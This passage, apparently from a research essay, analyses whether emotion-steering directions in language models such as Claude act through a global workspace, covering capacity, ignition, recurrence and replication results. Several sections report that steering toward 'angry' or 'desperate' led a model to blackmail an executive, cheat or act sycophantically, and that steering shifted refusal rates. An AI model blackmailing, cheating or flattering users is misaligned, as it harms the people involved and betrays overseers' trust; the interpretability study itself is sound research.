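| "Desperate" | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| "Hungry" | 11 | 8 | 3 |
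| Typical random direction | 9 | 8 | 1 |

In every case, eight changes look like general damage. "Desperate" shifts three more tasks than a typical random direction, but only one more than "hungry", so this is little evidence that emotion has an unusually wide influence. The experimenter should also report which tasks shifted, because four shifts in negotiation tasks would mean something different from shifts in negotiation, arithmetic, translation and planning.

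Comparing one emotion direction with 99 random directions is feasible. Ong and colleagues generated 1,920 replies for each direction, so the comparison would take 192,000 replies, about 1.5 times the roughly 128,000 they generated for each model.

### Effects that rise and then fall

Using a single breadth score also assumes that stronger steering produces more of the same effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude toward "angry", the rate of blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025, then declined. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair, which left it with nothing to threaten him with. The blackmail rate fell even though the steering was changing the model's behaviour more than it had at lower strengths.

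Suppose the rates of blackmail at five increasing steering strengths are 20%, 35%, 45%, 35% and 20%. A straight line fitted to these points is flat, so the task would be counted as unaffected under this method. Testing only at the highest strength would give the same result, while testing only at the middle one would show a large effect. The order of two emotions in a ranking of breadth could therefore depend on the strength chosen.

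Straight lines can still be suitable. Ong and colleagues found only small departures from a straight line, but they limited each direction to strengths at which the model still wrote normally. Sun, Li and colleagues found curves for reasoning that bend over a wider range. The best setting differed between tasks, with a higher level of dominance working best for mathematics than for easier tasks.

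It is better to report breadth at each strength and show the curve for every task. The experimenter can then count a task as changed if its score differs from the unsteered score at any strength. With five strengths and a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, up to 5% of unaffected tasks would be counted as changed, so the threshold must be stricter, and the experimenter must apply the same test to the random directions at five strengths. It also helps to record which action the model takes. If the possible outcomes include blackmail, public disclosure, protest and doing nothing, a shift from blackmail to disclosure counts as an effect even when the rate of blackmail returns to its starting point.

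### Modulation, broadcast or a change of character

If steering with an emotion direction changes a model's behavior on many unrelated tasks, there are at least four possible explanations. The direction may modulate many processes, supply content that those processes each use, change which words the model tends to choose, or change the character the model portrays.

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, reports a result that fits modulation. Glover recorded emotion-related activity in Gemma 3 1B during an experience and added part of it back when a similar situation came up. This alone had no significant effect on the model's decisions, 22% of which were good. With a written record of what had happened, the model made good choices 52% of the time, and adding the emotion-related activity raised this to 80%. The emotion seems to have strengthened the effect of knowledge without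 supplying any, as a gain would. But the result comes from one very small model, and a model that used the emotion as content might also need the record to identify which option the feeling concerns.

Berg and Kaiser's experiments suggest an effect on content more than a general increase in confidence or activity. When they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, as it should if the model uses the zone's pleasantness to answer. A general increase wouldn't produce that reversal. In a version where both the model and a person called Maya visited the zones, steering the passages about Maya's visits affected the model's prediction of her choice more than steering the passages about its own visits. The effect also extended to Sam, a person who had never visited either zone. The model therefore used the same information in several ways, although all of them concerned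 a choice between the same two zones.

An emotion direction could also affect unrelated tasks by making particular words more likely. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models at every layer along directions for valence and arousal. Lower arousal raised the refusal rate from 8% to 86% on one set of prompts, and higher arousal lowered it from 87% to 5% on another. Higher arousal also made the models more sycophantic, while nine random controls had little effect on either behaviour. The researchers think this happens partly because words that begin refusals, such as "sorry", differ in arousal and valence from words that begin compliant answers, such as "sure", so steering makes one group more likely and the rest of the reply continues from that opening.

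If so, a direction could change every task in which the first word matters, even if no process uses the emotion to make a decision. This can't easily explain the preference experiment on Claude, where the researchers steered only at the descriptions of the activities and the answers were "A" and "B". It also doesn't explain the choice between zones, because the steering was off by then and the zones' names were meaningless. A task battery could reduce the problem by using neutral answer labels and swapping them between trials.

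The remaining possibility is that steering makes one change to the character the model is portraying, and that this change affects everything the character does. Sofroniew and colleagues think that emotion directions are part of the machinery models use to portray characters, including the assistant who answers users. A desperate assistant might cheat, threaten people and write tersely for the same reason that a desperate person in a novel would. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail and made the model express fewer moral doubts, as we might expect of a bolder character.

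In that case, the number of affected tasks would overstate the number of separate influences. Ong and colleagues found something similar for ordinary behaviours, where a single pattern, from brief replies to long and detailed ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. When they applied the formula for the effective number of responders to the patterns of variation, they found fewer than five effective patterns among the 67 behaviours, compared with at least 23 in shuffled data. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the main pattern involves more than the number of words. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

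The same analysis could apply to emotions. Suppose "desperate" raises cheating by 20 points, raises risk-taking by 10 and lowers politeness by 6, while "afraid" raises cheating by 10, raises risk-taking by 5 and lowers politeness by 3. Each effect of "afraid" is half that of "desperate", so one underlying change could explain both. If "afraid" instead lowered cheating by 10 but still had the same effects on risk-taking and politeness, one change would no longer be enough. But a character can vary in several ways, so finding several patterns wouldn't rule out a change in character as the explanation.

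The experimenter could test this more directly by asking the steered model to predict what other people would do, such as a calm accountant or a reckless gambler. If steering changes the assistant's own choices but not these predictions, it has probably changed the character the model portrays. The experimenter could also hold activity along directions for the assistant's persona at its unsteered level and repeat all the tasks. If most of the changes disappear, the emotion affected those tasks through the character. If arithmetic, translation and planning still change, the emotion must also affect them in other ways, and replacing one emotion with another would show whether the model uses the emotion's content in those tasks.

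## Whether wide influence amounts to a global workspace

An emotion direction could affect most of a model's later components and its behaviour on many tasks without belonging to a global workspace. Workspace theory also requires limited capacity, sudden entry (ignition) and specialised modules that the workspace connects. In the brain, recurrent loops keep the workspace's content active. Gurnee and colleagues looked for several of these features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their evidence comes from directions for words, such as the names of countries, not emotion directions.

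### Capacity

To estimate how much the J-space holds at once, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the residual stream with a growing number of J-lens vectors. They stopped when adding another vector improved the match less than adding another random direction would. The count is close to zero in the first third of the layers and levels off at about 25 in the middle ones. These vectors never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explain.

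Several of the 25 words may reflect the same idea. After the model had read only the word "shark", the J-lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at each comma, and only one or two within a single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. When a list of animals changed to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

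These experiments partly answer Dehaene and Naccache's objection, in a first draft of their commentary, that human working memory holds only three or four items. They now think the J-space may hold something closer to a single "state of mind" than dozens of independent contents. But they are not sure its limits resemble human ones, because holding a concept in mind made Claude only moderately worse at silent arithmetic.

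Butlin and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that the standard lens could miss many of the concepts in a true workspace because it finds only those with single-token names. Gurnee and colleagues accept this limitation. It also affects the list experiments, because the displaced animals might remain in a form that the lens can't read.

### Ignition

Dehaene and Naccache's first draft also said that nobody had shown ignition in the J-space. In an experiment added later, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model ambiguous words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names:

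input = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

where e_A and e_B are the vectors that normally represent the two names at the model's input. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A, which doesn't require the J-lens.

In early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the activation was usually close to one country or the other, depending on the sentence. This resembles what happens when people see a stimulus at the threshold of awareness.

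Gradual processing could also produce a sharp switch. Suppose every layer increases the activation's distance from the midpoint between the two countries by 30%. A blend with α = 0.55 starts 0.05 from the midpoint, and after nine layers it is

0.05 × 1.3⁹ ≈ 0.53

from it, which is past the endpoint at 0.5. The blend would look like a definite choice although no layer had done anything sudden. However, the boundary would then keep getting sharper with depth, whereas in Claude it stayed about equally sharp after the 38% point. That favours a real transition at that depth.

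It is less clear that the transition has to do with a workspace. The full activation also switches sharply, though slightly later than the J-space part. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* found similar boundaries in other models, in experiments not designed to find a workspace. Blending two countries also tests which content prevails, while the theory is equally concerned with whether weak content enters the workspace at all. The graded-stimulus test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed would cover that case, for example by using an image at increasing contrast. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) makes this test more practical by extending the J-lens to models that process images.

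Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured how abruptly a property of a sentence, such as whether it is grammatical, becomes readable from one layer to the next. The average steepness was 130.0 in ordinary transformers and 68.7 in state-space models, which have no attention. When Rahbar shuffled the labels, the average fell to 11.8. But global workspace theory predicts a jump as the stimulus gets stronger, not as the signal passes through the layers. Rahbar also predicted that stronger input would make the transition steeper, but the results did not confirm this. The paper's formula gives the width of a transition, in layers, as 4.39 divided by the steepness. The averages for the two types of model therefore imply transitions of less than a tenth of a layer, so they may mostly reflect how often the fitted curve was a jump between neighbouring layers.

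### Modules and a unified stream

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules. In the brain, "global" is defined by the modules connected to the workspace. A transformer may instead consist of many overlapping circuits of different sizes. If so, there is no agreed list of recipients for judging whether an emotion direction that reaches 40% of later components reaches enough to count as global.

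Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can run together:

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and what effects it has.
3. The stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, connecting modules and broadcasting to all of them.

They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They mainly worry that the accessible representations might have little in common. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, each acting through its own mechanism. All would still appear in the J-lens, because it selects directions with large effects on later words.

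Two results from Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is a unified stream. One colour word displaces many animals, which suggests that contents compete for the same space, and the same few attention heads copy many J-lens vectors between positions. Butlin and colleagues reply that the scores for these heads are averages, so each head might copy only part of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also say they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and a unified stream would need a shared mechanism for entry.

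The two groups mostly agree on the third claim. Gurnee and colleagues say that Claude has many of a workspace's functions but only some of its architecture. Butlin and colleagues do not object to the name, and they think some of the theory's architectural requirements may be peculiar to humans. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he argues that Gurnee and colleagues drop most of the requirements for a workspace and keep those that naturally accompany reportability, which makes their claim trivial. This criticism is fair about the missing modules and loops but less persuasive about the country swaps, because a direction chosen for making the model say "China" did not also have to produce "Beijing" and "yuan".

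Even in a network with known modules, a broadcast channel does not guarantee that the recipients use what they receive. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a small language model in which one module has information on who holds each object and another has information on where each person is. The modules can communicate only through a workspace. When the model is asked where the football is, the second module might combine the holder's name with its own information, or it might pass on an answer worked out elsewhere. Accuracy is the same in both cases, and cutting the channel causes failure in both.

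He and Wu tested whether a message carries a finished answer or information that the receiver combines with its own knowledge. They transplanted a message from another input, chosen so that the two possibilities would lead to different answers. In 97% of 2,048 trials, their main models gave the answer that required combining the new message with the receiver's knowledge, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. Of two other models that differed only in their training data, one passed on finished answers and the other combined information.

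The same design would work for emotions. Suppose prompt 1 says that Ana is afraid, and that she goes to the kitchen when afraid and to the garden when angry. Prompt 2 says that Ana is angry, and that she goes to the library when angry. The experimenter transplants the emotion from prompt 2 into prompt 1 and asks where Ana goes.

| Answer | What the later components did |
|---|---|
| Kitchen | Ignored the transplanted emotion |
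| Library | Passed on the finished answer from prompt 2 |
| Garden | Combined the new emotion with the rule in prompt 1 |

Only "garden" would show the kind of use that broadcast requires. Counting the components that respond to the transplant could not distinguish "garden" from "library".

### Recurrence

Within a forward pass (one run through its layers), Claude has no equivalent of the brain's self-sustaining loop, which Dehaene and Naccache consider a key difference. They add that Claude only reacts to input, so it can't show the patterns of spontaneous activity that distinguish a conscious brain at rest from a sleeping or anaesthetised one. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which otherwise supports the workspace interpretation, notes that evidence from a single forward pass doesn't establish recurrence.

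Gurnee and colleagues reply first that depth can do the same work. A recurrent network that applies a function F to its state three times computes

F(F(F(h)))

and so does a stack of three layers that each apply F. Since the layers need not be identical, the stack can also compute things that the loop can't in the same number of steps. But this shows only that a transformer could imitate a loop, not that Claude does.

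The best evidence for step-by-step processing comes from Claude Opus 4.5. When it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the J-lens about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 appeared only near the end. The model therefore seems to use intermediate results in sequence, which is part of what a workspace does, but this result doesn't show that any content can sustain itself.

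Their second reply is that the model can write a token and read it back, which lets processing continue for as long as the text does. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. Attention makes up for some of this by retrieving activations from earlier positions, but a layer can retrieve only what earlier layers computed there.

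Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test of whether the J-space helps to hold information over time. People seem to need awareness to learn that one stimulus predicts another when a second or two separates them. In the version run on Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Preliminary results suggest that ablating the J-space impairs Claude's prediction of the last word when many words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent.

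Gurnee and colleagues also found that the top J-lens word often stays the same across neighbouring tokens in the middle layers. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the lens favours longer-lasting signals, so it may exaggerate this persistence. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because the same method finds almost no persistence in the early layers.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that steadily tracks a character's mood, so an emotion may persist by being retrieved through attention. Gurnee and colleagues compare attention to a proposed form of human memory in which temporary changes in synapses store an item until a cue reactivates it. On that view, an emotion could return to the workspace many times without staying there in between.

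### Replication on other models

Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace. A simpler reason for such a space is efficiency. If many later circuits might need a fact the model has looked up, such as Michael Jordan's sport, they can all read it from the same direction, much as different programs use a common interface in well-organised software. A concept that only one circuit uses would not need a shared direction, so a dedicated route from desperation to cheating could bypass the J-space.

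Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the lens from 25 passages of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their activations were unusually large. Anthropic used 1,000 passages but found that ten work almost as well.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
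| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into early, middle and late groups | Four or five less distinct groups, two or three of them in the middle |
| Finding concepts across languages and behind misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning a rhyme; silent arithmetic | Not replicated |

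Nanda thinks the replication's failures on rhyme planning and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the experiments or to Qwen being a weaker model. Results on these two tasks are among the best evidence that depth can substitute for recurrence, so the replication supports the existence of accessible concepts more strongly than it supports a workspace that processes them in sequence.

On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean?". When the team steered Qwen away from these tokens, it more often missed puns, such as the remark that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat. The result is preliminary because it rests on six prompts with 50 replies each, and ablating the tokens had little effect. But it suggests that the J-space may contain requests for a kind of processing as well as concepts to process, which would make broadcast harder to distinguish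 from modulation.

Huang and Wang studied image-processing models of different sizes and from different developers. They found that concepts were readable in these models and that intervening on the concepts affected several tasks, though the internal organisation of these effects varied between models. Concepts became readable early in training, but the models learned only later to select the ones a question required. Being able to read an emotion in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model can select it for use.

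### A second method that points to the middle layers

A separate line of work identified the middle layers as important without using the J-lens. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured how pairs of attention heads share information. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

total information about Y = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

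Redundant information is available from either source alone, like the temperature on two identical thermometers. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if you toss two fair coins, seeing one gives you no information about whether they landed the same way up, but you know once you see both.

The researchers had models write 100-token replies and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For one model, they used experts instead of heads; experts are blocks that process only some of the tokens. In all four model families, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy near the input and output. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced performance on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.

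This supports the idea that the middle layers integrate information, as a workspace should, but it is not evidence of broadcast. In fact, broadcast alone would tend to produce redundancy. If "desperate" reached 50 heads and made all their outputs larger, we could detect it from any one head's output. The method also records only the length of the heads' outputs, not what they represent, and it leaves out MLP blocks.

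*From cacophony to hierarchy* treats the synergistic core, the J-space and the emotion directions as three independent lines of evidence for the same kind of structure. Their locations do agree, but this is weak evidence because the J-space runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude, so almost anything that peaks in the middle of a model would overlap with it. Nobody has shown that the emotion directions belong to either the synergistic core or the J-space.

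### An emotion direction outside the workspace

A representation can have very wide effects without going through the J-space. When Claude continues a Spanish passage, the language affects every word it writes, yet swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space leaves the continuation in Spanish. An emotion direction could work similarly. If it resembles the concept vectors that Gurnee and colleagues measured, about 93% of its variance lies outside the J-space, and that part might affect tone and caution in almost every reply. Under workspace theory, those effects would belong in the same class as the effects of masked words that speed up people's responses without their awareness.

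Several theories of emotion do not require a global workspace. Simon's interrupts, Cosmides and Tooby's coordinated changes and Oatley and Johnson-Laird's basic modes could all occur without one. But wide influence is not sufficient under any of these theories. A direction that made every process slightly less accurate would be neither an interruption nor a coordinated response. A mode also has to last long enough to organise what the system does, and the emotion directions in Claude mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text. The evidence for a lasting mode is therefore weaker than the evidence that emotion directions affect behaviour.

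Conversely, an emotion concept could be in the workspace without the model being in an emotional state. Butlin and colleagues point out that thinking something is bad doesn't itself feel bad, and that many researchers believe emotional experience depends on representations of the body. The J-space contains representations tied to words, so the presence of "afraid" there might correspond only to thinking about fear.

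An experimenter could test whether an emotion direction acts as workspace content by checking whether it takes up some of the workspace's limited capacity. The model would do silent arithmetic while copying an unrelated sentence, and the experimenter would steer it toward "desperate", toward a neutral concept such as "volcano", or along matched random directions. If "desperate" takes up capacity as workspace content, it should displace the intermediate results about as much as "volcano" does. The experimenter could then steer with only the part of "desperate" that lies outside the J-space, while holding the emotion's J-space content at its ordinary level. If the model still does the arithmetic correctly but becomes less cautious across many other tasks, the emotion direction has a wide influence that does not depend on the J-space.
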